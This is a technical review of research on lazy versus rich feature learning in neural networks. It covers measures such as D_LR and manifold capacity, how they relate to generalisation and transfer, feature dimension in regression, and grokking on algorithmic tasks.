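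The comparison with NC1 is also weaker than it looks. The standard NC1 measure divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, so it does not depend on the overall size of the representations. Dividing by near-zero variances is numerically unstable, so Nam and colleagues added 0.0001 to the between-class variance in every direction. In most directions this constant is far larger than the between-class variance, so their NC1 values are roughly 10,000 times the total within-class variance, which does depend on that size. The last two rows of the table confirm this ratio. The richest network had to produce outputs 100 times as large as those of the laziest, and may simply have had larger representations. The test therefore does not show that the spread of each class relative to the distance between classes would rank the networks incorrectly.

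The second test used strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate. The feature kernel changed a lot, although the network learned almost nothing. D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, away from the rich end of its scale. The NC1 measure fell from 120,000 to nearly zero, but the added constant again explains this. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) points out that the standard measure does not go to zero when all representations shrink to one point.

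Shrinking the weights would not by itself change D_LR or kernel similarity, because multiplying every weight in a ReLU network without biases by the same factor changes only the overall scale, which CKA ignores. If the network had biases, the changes probably came from them. The input signal shrinks at every layer until it is tiny compared with the biases, so the outputs hardly depend on the input. A D_LR of 1.0 would then describe a network that has learned neither richly nor lazily.

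In the clearest test, Nam and colleagues fixed the regime directly by training a convolutional network on handwritten digits either in full or with every layer except the readout frozen. The fully trained network had a D_LR of 0.043 and a test accuracy of 99.1%, compared with 0.51 and 96.8% for the frozen one. They found a similar gap on digits with labels encoded in the pixels.

### Learning rate, architecture and batch normalisation

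Nam and colleagues then used D_LR to study training choices whose effect on richness they did not know in advance. In the table, the ResNet-18 and the MLP without a listed setting come from a separate comparison of architectures.

| Network and data | Setting | D_LR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Learning rate 0.005 | 0.053 | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Learning rate 0.05 | 0.025 | 78.3% |
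| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Learning rate 0.2 | 0.039 | 74.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | No weight decay | 0.05 | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay 0.0001 | 0.015 | 94.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay 0.001 | 0.003 | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.026 | 94.8% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.48 | 55.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalisation | 0.66 | 21.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | With batch normalisation | 0.073 | 72.0% |

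The largest difference came from batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity using its mean and variance over a small batch of inputs. Two VGG-16 networks, one with batch normalisation and one without, each fitted at least 99.5% of their training images. With batch normalisation, only about 100 directions in the last layer had substantial variance, one for each class. Without it, the variance decayed gradually over many more directions, and layers 3 to 6 produced similar features. Nam and colleagues infer that the convolutional layers in this second network had learned little and that training mainly changed the final, fully connected layers.

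They describe this as a shift from lazy to rich learning. Low-rank features alone do not establish that shift, and the group did not report how far either network's features had moved from initialisation. Batch normalisation also changes the activations directly, so the two networks could have had different D_LR values before training.

Weight decay lowered D_LR further, but the ResNet-18 trained without it already had a value of 0.05. Nam and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone produces most of the low-rank structure. The ResNet-18 concentrated on ten features after one epoch and continued to do so, whereas the MLP began to use additional features around epoch 30.

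To explain a D_LR above zero, Nam and colleagues also plot the variance of each principal direction of the representation and how much that direction contributes to the outputs. A network can have a high D_LR because its outputs use many weak directions, or because its representation contains strong directions that the outputs don't use. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 with the lowest learning rate had the first pattern, and its outputs used well over 100 directions.

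### Capacity in VGG-11 and ResNet-18

Manifold capacity measures how separable the classes are, rather than how closely the features match the outputs. Chou and colleagues trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and controlled richness through the output scale, as in earlier experiments by Chizat and colleagues. They trained five networks at each level of richness and measured the 512-neuron layer before the readout, using 50 randomly chosen test images from each of the ten classes.

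In both architectures, richer training produced larger increases in capacity, as it did in VGG-11 with weight decay. These results extend the evidence from artificial point clouds to real images, but they support only a ranking within each architecture.

Chou and colleagues also measured VGG-11 after every training step and identified four geometric stages:

1. In the clustering stage, the class manifolds become more compact.
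2. In the structuring stage, the alignment between manifolds increases.
3. In the separating stage, the alignment decreases and the manifolds move apart.
4. In the stabilising stage, the alignment between class centres decreases further.

Training and test accuracy levelled off early, so they did not show these stages. The first stage resembles the beginning of NC1, and the falling alignment between centres in the last two stages is expected as class means approach equal spacing. The rise in alignment during the second stage does not fit a steady approach to collapse, and comparing only the start and end of training would not show it.

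The evidence for the stages is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. Chou and colleagues show the stages only for VGG-11, and their plot rescales each measure to between 0 and 1, so a small change looks as large as a big one. It is unclear whether lazy networks or other architectures go through the same stages.

### Few outputs, balanced targets and the last layer

D_LR works best when a network has far fewer outputs than neurons in its last layer. Suppose the representation varies equally in m directions and the outputs use k of them. Then

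D_LR = 1 − √(k/m)

With m = 200, D_LR is 0.79 for ten classes (k = 9) and 0.30 for 100 classes (k = 99), even though the features are equally spread out, so values on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are not directly comparable. If the outputs use every direction in the representation, D_LR depends only on how equal the variances are, and equals 1 − √(PR/m), where PR is the participation ratio. D_LR would therefore be 0 even for a lazy linear network whose target uses all its inputs equally.

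Nam and colleagues also assume that the target functions are uncorrelated and equally strong, as in classification with balanced classes. The linear networks with ten inputs show what can happen when the strengths differ. Their target has two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, and the imbalance λ between their layers is varied. D_LR has two versions, because the practical calculation in the appendix of Nam and colleagues' paper replaces the projection P with the matrix of inner products between outputs. The versions agree when a network fits balanced classes perfectly, but they differ for these networks.

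| λ | Learning | D_LR with projection | D_LR with output inner products |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Close to lazy, large first layer | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0 | Rich | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10 | Close to lazy, large readout | 0.21 | Below 0.001 |

The projection ranks the rich network first, although its features have unequal strengths, which makes its D_LR nonzero. The practical version ranks a nearly lazy network first. When the readout is large, the variances of the hidden features become proportional to the squared strengths of the modes, as those of the outputs are, so the two sets of variances match almost perfectly. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that networks with the same outputs can have different D_LR values on unequal targets, depending on how training divides the strength between features and readout. A related problem is that class imbalance can merge the representations of several rare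 classes into one point.

The third restriction is to the last layer. Nam and colleagues examined earlier layers too, but found it hard to tell lazy from rich learning there. Features in those layers still pass through nonlinear operations, so their inner products may not match those of the outputs even if the features are useful. Earlier layers can also be wide, with up to 65,536 activations in the ResNet-18, so the calculation takes a lot of compute.

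They argue that the last layer has the strongest low-rank bias and is therefore the best one to measure. As evidence, they trained a network one layer at a time, giving each layer its own temporary readout. The features collapsed as early as the second layer and then stopped improving, which did not happen when all the layers were trained together. But a network can learn richly without a low-rank last layer. For example, a wide, frozen random layer placed after several trained ones could spread their features over many directions and raise D_LR.

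### Comparing D_LR and capacity

No study appears to have measured D_LR and capacity on the same networks. Nam and colleagues compared D_LR with kernel similarity, weight size and NC1. In 2025, Chou and colleagues compared capacity with accuracy, weight change and two measures of alignment with the labels. In 2026, they used critical dimension alongside linear probes and the alignment between the last-layer tangent kernel and the labels, but not D_LR. Both groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but Chou's group varied the output scale while Nam's varied weight decay and other settings, so their published results cannot be compared directly.

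The two measures should agree when a classifier approaches complete collapse, because D_LR then approaches 0 and capacity approaches its maximum of about 2 if each class counts as one manifold. They could disagree in the experiment with 100 Gaussian clouds and two labels. A network that merged all the clouds with the same label would have a D_LR close to 0, but a very low capacity if each cloud counts as a manifold. Since capacity increased with richness in that experiment, either the richest networks did not approach a D_LR of 0, or the two measures would have ranked some of the networks differently. Calculating D_LR for those networks would show which, and requires only their recorded activations and outputs.

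## Rich geometry and performance on new data

D_LR and manifold capacity can rank image classifiers by richness, but the richest network does not always perform best on new data. Rich training builds a representation from whatever features predict the training targets. That representation stops being useful if its features no longer predict the right answer, or if a new task needs information that training removed.

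### A rich network that ignored the digits

An experiment by Nam and colleagues shows how rich learning can fail. They encoded a label in the first ten pixels of each image, using 60,000 training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The encoded labels were correct in the training images but random in the test images. A network could fit the training data by reading the ten pixels or by recognising the digit, but only recognising the digit would work on the test images.

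The results for the four-layer MLP, trained either in full or with a random, frozen representation, were as follows.

| | All layers trained (rich) | Only the readout trained (lazy) |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 98.7% |
| Test accuracy | 10.0% | 74.4% |
| D_LR | 0.0087 | 0.63 |

A network that follows a random label is right one time in ten, so the rich network evidently relied only on the encoding. D_LR still correctly identifies this network as rich because it does not depend on the network's accuracy.

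The low-rank bias of rich training helps explain the failure. The ten pixels predict the training labels perfectly, so training can strengthen the few features that respond to them and leave the rest weak. Random features cannot single out these pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical digit image has a squared length of about 90, and the label pixel adds only 1. The lazy network's features therefore mostly reflect the digit. Its accuracy still fell by 24 points between training and test images, which suggests that it also used the encoding to some extent.

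Nam and colleagues also measured the quality of the features, meaning how well the strongest ones can express the correct labels on test data. The rich network's outputs depended only on its ten strongest features, which were irrelevant to the correct labels. This measure distinguishes useful features from useless ones, but it requires the correct test labels, so researchers cannot use it to predict a failure.

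The experiment proves that rich geometry can accompany useless features, but not that this is common. If the test images had kept the correct encoding, the rich network would presumably have classified nearly all of them correctly.

### Features learned from random labels

Rich geometry can appear even when there is nothing general to learn. Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images after shuffling some or all of the labels.

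| Labels shuffled | D_LR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 95.0% |
| 10% | 0.042 | 66.1% |
| All | 0.034 | 9.5% |

The best and worst networks had almost the same D_LR, and the difference between them was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Göring and colleagues argue more generally that the strength of feature learning is decoupled from generalisation. Besides the kernel-change tests described earlier, they examined two kinds of measure. One counts how many last-layer features a network needs to express 95% of its learned function. This count could not distinguish true from shuffled labels on either CIFAR-10 or the synthetic staircase functions.

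The other measure, feature dimensionality, is the fraction of a hidden direction that belongs to a given input feature. It is 1 for a feature that shares its direction with no other, and 1/2 for one that shares it equally with one other feature. After training on 20,000 staircase examples with true labels, a few input features had substantial values in the first layer and the rest had values near zero, as expected of a good solution. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels. In the final layer, however, the network trained on shuffled labels showed the pattern expected of feature learning, despite a test loss of 6.4, while the network trained on true labels did not, despite a test loss of 0.0000002.

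These results show that strong feature learning does not guarantee useful features. The results are weaker evidence about networks trained on correct labels, where the strength of feature learning and the quality of the features can rise together. When Nam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on increasing amounts of CIFAR-10 data, test error and D_LR both began to fall faster at around 1,000 images.

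### From ten classes to a hundred

Features learned from correct labels can still be too specialised for a new task. Chou and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at increasing levels of richness. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer representations of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes. Probe accuracy rose as the networks entered the rich regime, at an inverse scale factor of around 0.1, then fell sharply at around 1. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on corrupted versions of its images kept improving as training became richer, so neither measure would have revealed the drop on CIFAR-100.

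Neural collapse illustrates why too much compression should hurt transfer. If a network mapped every image, including those from new classes, to one of ten points, a probe could assign only one label to each point. It could then recognise at most ten of the 100 classes, so its accuracy could not exceed 10%. A milder loss of information could explain the fall that Chou and colleagues observed.

The capacity of the CIFAR-100 classes rose and fell with probe accuracy, but the geometric changes behind the fall differed between architectures. In VGG-11, the manifold radius and centre-axis alignment increased; the latter measures how much one class varies along the direction of another class's centre. In ResNet-18, the manifold dimension increased instead. An experimenter who tracked only one of these properties could therefore miss the failure in the other architecture.

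### Predicting poor transfer from the training classes

Measuring the new classes requires data from them, which developers may not have. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested whether the geometry of the original classes could predict poor transfer. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed. Every network exceeded 99% accuracy on its training data and reached 88% to 95% on test images. The group then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

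Networks whose CIFAR-10 classes had a low manifold dimension and a low "utility" tended to transfer worse. Utility, Ψ, is a number from 0 to 1 that turns the earlier approximation for capacity into an exact formula:

capacity = Ψ(1 + 1/R²) / D

As classes shrink towards points, 1/R² grows without limit but capacity cannot exceed about 2, so Ψ falls towards 0. A low utility therefore indicates that the network has compressed its classes more than was necessary to separate them.

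The group compared these measures with several alternatives:

- **Test accuracy on CIFAR-10** and the sparsity of the activations had weak and inconsistent correlations with transfer.
- **Neural collapse measures** and scores based on the network's confidence were less consistent than manifold dimension and utility.
- **Numerical rank** worked in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with standard stochastic gradient descent.
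- **The participation ratio of each class** was also a strong predictor, so the result does not depend entirely on capacity theory.

The pattern did not extend to corrupted CIFAR-10 images, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Corruption leaves the classes unchanged, so classifying these images does not require the distinctions the network discarded between images of the same class.

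High manifold dimension also does not always indicate good generalisation. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have very high dimension but generalise poorly, and they restrict their claim to networks with similar accuracy on the original classes. This fits the rise and fall in the 2025 experiment. Moving away from the lazy regime adds useful features, but compressing the classes too far removes information that other tasks need.

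### Choosing between pretrained networks

The group next applied the finding to 20 ImageNet architectures from the software library PyTorch, each available with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had higher manifold dimension and utility would transfer better, and tested this with linear probes on nine other image datasets.

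In one RegNet model, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.95% to 80.88% but lowered the manifold dimension from 11.06 to 8.60. Probe accuracy on aircraft types fell from 42.75% to 25.86%, and on car models from 53.89% to 40.58%.

The published results list 14 architectures for which the measures gave a clear prediction, which makes 126 comparisons across the nine datasets. Counting the outcomes of three simple rules on these comparisons gives:

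| Rule for choosing the weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Higher manifold dimension and utility | 92 of 126 (73%) |
| Always the older weights | 85 of 126 (67%) |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 of 126 (32%), with one tie |

Chou and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy predicted transfer correctly in 37.22% of comparisons, which matches 67 of the 180 across all 20 architectures. On either count, geometry predicted transfer much better than accuracy did. But the geometric measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, so they did only slightly better than a rule that ignores geometry. Eight of the 14 were RegNets, which probably share much of their training procedure. For the three vision transformers, geometry predicted transfer correctly in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

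The advantage also depends on keeping the representation frozen. When the group trained all the layers on the new task, both sets of weights eventually reached similar accuracy, though accuracy sometimes rose faster at first with the older weights.

### Higher dimension in 52 ImageNet models

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families and found that the more accurate models had higher-dimensional representations in the last layer, as measured by participation ratio. This may seem surprising, because rich training usually removes directions that the task does not need.

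Model size could have produced this correlation by raising both quantities. To control for size, Yadav predicted each quantity from the logarithm of the number of parameters and correlated the prediction errors. The partial correlation was 0.75 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.67 for ImageNet images.

A network can compress its representations and still have a high participation ratio, because a classifier with more classes needs more dimensions. Complete neural collapse with C classes gives a participation ratio of C − 1, which is 999 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Suppose two networks have no variation within classes, and their class means vary equally along 100 directions in the first and 500 in the second. The second network has the higher participation ratio, but it is closer to complete collapse and may separate the classes better.

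Yadav's smaller experiments fit this explanation:

| Task | Ratio at complete collapse | Measured ratios | More accurate networks have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class sentiment, 8 text models | 1 | 1.27 to 4.43 | Lower ratios (r = −0.96) |
| Three-class inference between sentences, 4 text models | 2 | 1.89 to 5.21 | Lower ratios (r = −0.94) |
| CIFAR-10, 11 image models | 9 | 1.9 to 4.2 | Higher ratios |

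In each row, the more accurate networks tend to be closer to the value for complete collapse, even though the correlation changes sign. Yadav did not test this explanation, and it does not account for every result. A separate ResNet-18 in the same study had a participation ratio of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, close to the complete-collapse value of 9, but an accuracy of only 86.8%. The ResNet-18 in the table's last row had a ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4%.

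The ImageNet models with higher accuracy also compressed their representations more, with a larger drop in participation ratio between the first and last layers (r = −0.65). They still tended to end with higher ratios, so their first layers must have had much higher ratios than those of less accurate models.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the Levina–Bickel estimator to estimate the local intrinsic dimension of representations in pretrained vision models (*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*). They found that models with a lower local dimension had higher ImageNet accuracy. The correlation weakened as the neighbourhoods used for the estimate grew. Ansuini and colleagues had earlier found a similar relation in image classifiers.

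These findings are compatible with Yadav's, because points with identical covariance can have different intrinsic dimensions. If the classes form tight clusters spread over many directions, the participation ratio is high but each image differs from its nearest neighbours in only a few ways. A good classifier can therefore have both a high linear dimension and a low local dimension.

### What a comparison of finished models cannot show

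None of these correlations show whether the more accurate models learned more richly, because a collection of finished models doesn't include measurements at initialisation or let researchers control how richly the models learned.

The models also differ in architecture, layer width and training procedure, and models from the same family are not independent observations. Controlling for the number of parameters removes only one difference between them. Layer width matters in particular because the participation ratio cannot exceed the number of neurons. A modern architecture could have both a wide last layer and high accuracy without either causing the other.

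A correlation across architectures can reverse within each one. Suppose better training raises one architecture's accuracy from 70% to 72% while its dimension falls from 20 to 15, and another's from 80% to 82% while its dimension falls from 40 to 35. Across all four networks, higher dimension goes with higher accuracy, but better training lowered the dimension in both architectures. Similarly, in 13 of the 14 architectures in the PyTorch comparison, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy had the lower manifold dimension, although manifold dimension describes single classes while Yadav's measure covers all the images together.

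Yadav tried to show that geometry affects accuracy by adding noise to the last-layer activations of trained CIFAR-10 networks. In ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In DenseNet-121, it raised the ratio by 666 and lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Yadav concludes that changing the geometry causes the loss of accuracy. But noise disrupts the readout's inputs directly, which could lower accuracy regardless of any change in dimension. Higher dimension also goes with lower accuracy here, the opposite of the relation across ImageNet models.

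Removing dimensions gives clearer evidence of what the readout needs. When Yadav projected the ResNet-18 representation onto its largest principal components, keeping nine of the 512 lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points, while keeping eight lowered it by about 3 points. Ten collapsed classes would also span nine dimensions. Most of the discarded directions were unnecessary for CIFAR-10, though they might be needed to recognise other classes.

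### When regression features have too few dimensions

Compression can reduce a regression network's accuracy even on its original task, because the features have to preserve continuous variation in the targets. A classifier can map all the images of a class to a single point and still give the right answer, because those images share one target.

Dong and colleagues compared the intrinsic dimension of the last-layer features with that of the targets. Their tasks included controlling simulated robots and predicting numerical properties of images. One robot, the half-cheetah, required six output values with an estimated intrinsic dimension of 5.27. The group varied the network's architecture and weight decay, and found different relations between feature dimension and test error:

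| Feature dimension | Data | Relation to test error |
|---|---|---|
| Below that of the targets | Any | Error falls as dimension rises |
| Above that of the targets | Few examples or noisy targets | Error rises with dimension |
| Above that of the targets | Many examples and clean targets | Error continues to fall as dimension rises |

With few examples or noisy targets, the error was therefore lowest when the two dimensions were about equal. Dong and colleagues suggest that networks use additional dimensions to fit the noise in individual training examples. With plentiful, clean data, the additional dimensions do not have this drawback.

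The group also proved that smooth features with fewer dimensions than the targets cannot reproduce every target exactly. For example, a smooth curve cannot cover every point of a square. But a long enough curve can pass as close as desired to every point, so the theorem does not by itself set a minimum error. The linear readout makes the restriction more serious because it can stretch or project a curved set of features but cannot bend it into a new shape.

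Weight decay can produce this restriction during training. In a simplified model that treats the features as free parameters, Dong and colleagues showed that even very weak weight decay confines the features to as many linear dimensions as there are outputs. Beyond a certain strength, it also removes the output directions with the least variance, which can bring the intrinsic dimension below that of the targets.

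Underfitting could also explain the high error. Strong weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training data closely, and the networks with the lowest feature dimension had high training error as well as high test error. Their low dimension could be a symptom of underfitting rather than its cause. Dong and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational and do not claim that changing the dimension directly would improve generalisation.

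The group proposes using feature dimension to choose between trained networks. When networks controlled a simulated running robot from camera images, those with similar validation errors could perform very differently in the simulator. Performance was best when the features and targets had about the same dimension. Developers rarely know whether their data are plentiful and clean enough for more dimensions to help, so the group recommends testing both the networks with the highest feature dimension and those whose feature dimension is closest to that of the targets.

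## Delayed generalisation in algorithmic tasks

Some small networks reach 100% accuracy on their training data while failing on almost all other data, and perform well on new data only after much more training. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking. Because the geometry of these networks and their performance on new data both change within a single training run, researchers can track how the two change together, which they cannot do by comparing finished networks.

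The standard example is modular addition, where the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 gives 2. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 5 as close to 6. Experimenters train the network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest. The network can fit the training pairs by memorising them, but this does not help it with the others.

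Networks that generalise on this task represent numbers as waves, a finding by Nanda and colleagues that *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reviews. For a frequency k, let ω = 2πk/p. The network represents a number n by cos ωn and sin ωn, and can then use the identity

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

A similar identity gives sin ω(a + b). From these two values, the readout can score each possible answer c by cos ω(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The same calculation works for every pair, including those missing from the training data.

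### A lazy start and a misaligned kernel

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a transition from lazy to rich training. The network first fits its training data with almost unchanged features. These features suit the task badly, so the network performs poorly on new data. The features then change slowly, and test performance improves once they match the task. The delay requires that the network start in the lazy regime and that its initial tangent kernel align poorly with the target. The training set must also be large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.

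Their simplest model has N hidden neurons and readout weights fixed at 1:

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The target is ½(β·x)², a quadratic function of one hidden direction β. The inputs have D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/D. A larger α makes training lazier, and a larger ε aligns the initial kernel better with quadratic functions. The kernel's eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text prints ε in place of ε², but the derivation in its appendix gives the square.)

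The number of examples a kernel method needs is roughly the reciprocal of the relevant eigenvalue. For the quadratic target with D = 100 and ε = 0.25, that is about 80,000 examples, while a network that learns features needs closer to D. If the training set is between these two sizes, the network can generalise only by changing its features.

The output is αw̄·x + (αε/2)xᵀMx, where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors wᵢ and M is the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. Kumar and colleagues split the test error into a part that depends on w̄ and parts that depend on the mismatch between M and ββᵀ. In a network that grokked, the linear part grew first, which raised the test loss. The test loss fell only when the linear part later shrank and M turned towards β.

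This model also predicts how much the dimension of the hidden layer should change. In a wide network, the total inputs to the hidden neurons have the same participation ratio as M. At initialisation M is the identity matrix, so the ratio is D. A perfect solution needs M = ββᵀ/(αε), which has a participation ratio of 1. However, Kumar and colleagues subtracted the initial output in their experiments, so only the change in M has to equal ββᵀ/(αε). If D is 100 and training adds 10 to the eigenvalue along β, the participation ratio falls only to 55.

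Kumar and colleagues varied the conditions separately:

- **Laziness.** Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it made grokking disappear. The same was true of a one-layer transformer on modular addition.
- **Kernel alignment.** They replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel, ordered from the largest eigenvalue. The network generalised at once on the first eigenvector, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th.
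- **Amount of data.** The network failed to generalise from 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalised without a clear delay with 500.

Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay in a two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23, and the network's weights grew during training. This conflicts with earlier explanations, in which weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches a simpler solution. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by pushing a network out of the lazy regime. In their transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

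Theoretical work supports this mechanism in suitable limits. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with large initial weights and small weight decay, a network stays near the solution of a kernel method for a long time and then abruptly moves away from it. *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues) derives a formula for the gap between training and test loss in Kumar's model and links grokking to repeated training on the same examples.

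### Rank before and after grokking

Rich training should produce a representation with few directions beyond those needed to produce the outputs. Nam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97, using D_LR, a measure that compares the last-layer features with the span of the outputs.

| Training step | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
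| 200 | 100% | 5.2% | 0.51 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.11 |

The features became much closer to the minimum that the outputs need, while training accuracy stayed the same. This is consistent with the network entering the rich regime late in training. We cannot tell from only two checkpoints whether D_LR began to fall before test accuracy rose. Memorisation does not always produce a high D_LR, since Nam and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a low value even with shuffled image labels.

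The weights show a similar pattern. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, links grokking to a simultaneous drop in the rank of the weight matrices. Weight decay itself favours low-rank weights, and most grokking experiments use a lot of it, so this drop is weaker evidence of a change of regime than a drop without weight decay would be.

Two studies tested whether low dimension causes generalisation. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, found that dimension collapsed before grokking in every setting tested, including modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. Kazanskii then added a penalty to the loss to change the dimension of the hidden representations. Depending on the target dimension and the timing, networks generalised up to 52 times sooner than with standard training. *Spectral Entropy Collapse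 as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) controlled the size of the weights and concluded that spectral entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank, was the more immediate cause of the delay.

These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they do not isolate the effect of dimension. A penalty on the spectrum also changes the gradients that reach every earlier layer. A large speed-up does not show that dimension is the cause either, because grokking can be accelerated without penalising dimension. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* cites an experiment that sped it up more than 50-fold by amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient.

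### Critical dimension before generalisation begins

If features stay nearly fixed until grokking begins, the classes should not become easier to separate before then. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou and colleagues tested this prediction with critical dimension, which falls as classes become more separable. They trained an MLP and a transformer on each of three tasks, with three random seeds:

- **Modular addition** with p = 113, which has 6,328 pairs if order is ignored and a number cannot pair with itself.
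- **Permutation composition**, where the network receives two of the 120 ways of reordering five objects and must name the reordering that results from applying both.
- **Sparse parity**, where the input is 40 values of +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to discover which three.

They took generalisation to begin when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum, or 60% accuracy for sparse parity, where guessing gives 50%. Critical dimension fell gradually from early in training. By the time generalisation began, it had completed 20% to 80% of its total fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data.

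The test figures matter more for the dispute, because a network that memorises partly through its hidden layers makes its training examples easier to separate without learning anything that applies to new ones. At the low end of the range, where 5% of the fall came before generalisation began, the representation of test data had hardly improved by then. The percentages also don't measure speed, so even a large share of the fall can reflect slow learning if the period before generalisation takes up most of the run.

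Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) reached a partly different conclusion on image classification in *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*. The tangent kernel moved far from its initial state well before test accuracy rose, which also contradicts the idea of a strictly lazy early phase. But manifold capacity rose rapidly just as generalisation began, and it did not rise sharply when generalisation was not delayed.

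The choice of scale could explain part of the contrast between a gradual change and a sudden one. For two classes, capacity is 2 divided by critical dimension. Suppose critical dimension falls steadily from 20 to 2, so that capacity rises from 0.1 to 1. Halfway through the fall, when critical dimension is 11, capacity is only 0.18 and has completed 9% of its total rise. The same training run therefore looks gradual when measured by critical dimension and abrupt when measured by capacity. The tasks also differ, so this may not be the whole explanation.

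### Is the readout biased, or the features?

Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the representation improving slowly while the readout adapts quickly to the training data. To measure the readout's bias, they calculated the alignment between the last-layer tangent kernel and the labels on training inputs and on test inputs, and took the difference.

They show what this alignment means in an idealised case. Suppose an experimenter freezes the representation and trains a new readout from zero with squared error. If the features are centred and the classes balanced, the loss on n inputs initially falls at a rate of

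tr(YKYᵀ)/n²

where K contains the inner products between the representations and Y contains the labels. Alignment is this quantity with the effect of overall scale removed. A positive gap between training and test alignment means that the features would let a new readout make faster initial progress on the training labels than on the test labels.

In the permutation MLP, the gap peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and shrank towards zero as the network generalised. Across the tasks, the gap was typically largest after training accuracy reached 100% and before the network began to generalise.

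But neither K nor Y contains any readout weights, so the gap is a property of the features, which group the training inputs by label better than they group the test inputs. Any readout trained on these features would perform better on the training data than on the test data. The result therefore shows that the representation had partly memorised the training set, but not that the readout caused the gap. Comparing the network with a linear probe would separate the two possibilities.

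As controls, Chou and colleagues trained versions of the networks that did not grok, and found much smaller gaps. The controls differed from the grokking versions in several ways. In the table, each arrow runs from the grokking version to the control, and β scales the readout.

| Task and network | β | Training examples | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, MLP | 1 → 0.005 | 3,164 → 3,797 | Learning rate × 20 |
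| Addition, transformer | 2 → 0.3 | 3,797 in both | Learning rate × 6.7 |
| Permutations, MLP | 1 → 0.01 | 6,000 → 10,800 | Shorter training |
| Permutations, transformer | 1 → 0.1 | 5,760 → 10,800 | Learning rate × 10, weight decay 1 → 0.01 |
| Sparse parity, MLP | 1 → 0.1 | 1,200 → 5,000 | Learning rate × 10 |
| Sparse parity, transformer | 1 in both | 1,000 → 5,000 | Learning rate halved, weight decay 0.1 → 0.01 |

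More training data usually brings training and test features closer together, whether or not a network would otherwise grok. The number of training examples stayed the same only for the transformer on modular addition. The sparse-parity transformer is the least reliable case, because it grokked with only one of its three seeds.

The controls may even support Kumar's account. One appendix of *Two Speeds of Learning* describes training with a large β as rich, while another describes it as lazy. The second description matches Kumar's convention and the usual theory of output scale. If it is correct, five of the six controls made training richer, and grokking disappeared, as Kumar and colleagues would predict.

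### How much of the lazy-to-rich account survives

The early fall in critical dimension is evidence against a strict reading of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay nearly fixed until generalisation begins. Kumar and colleagues had already found an exception in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which quickly departed from its linear approximation but still grokked. They concluded that the transition from lazy to rich training is a sufficient but not necessary mechanism for delayed generalisation.

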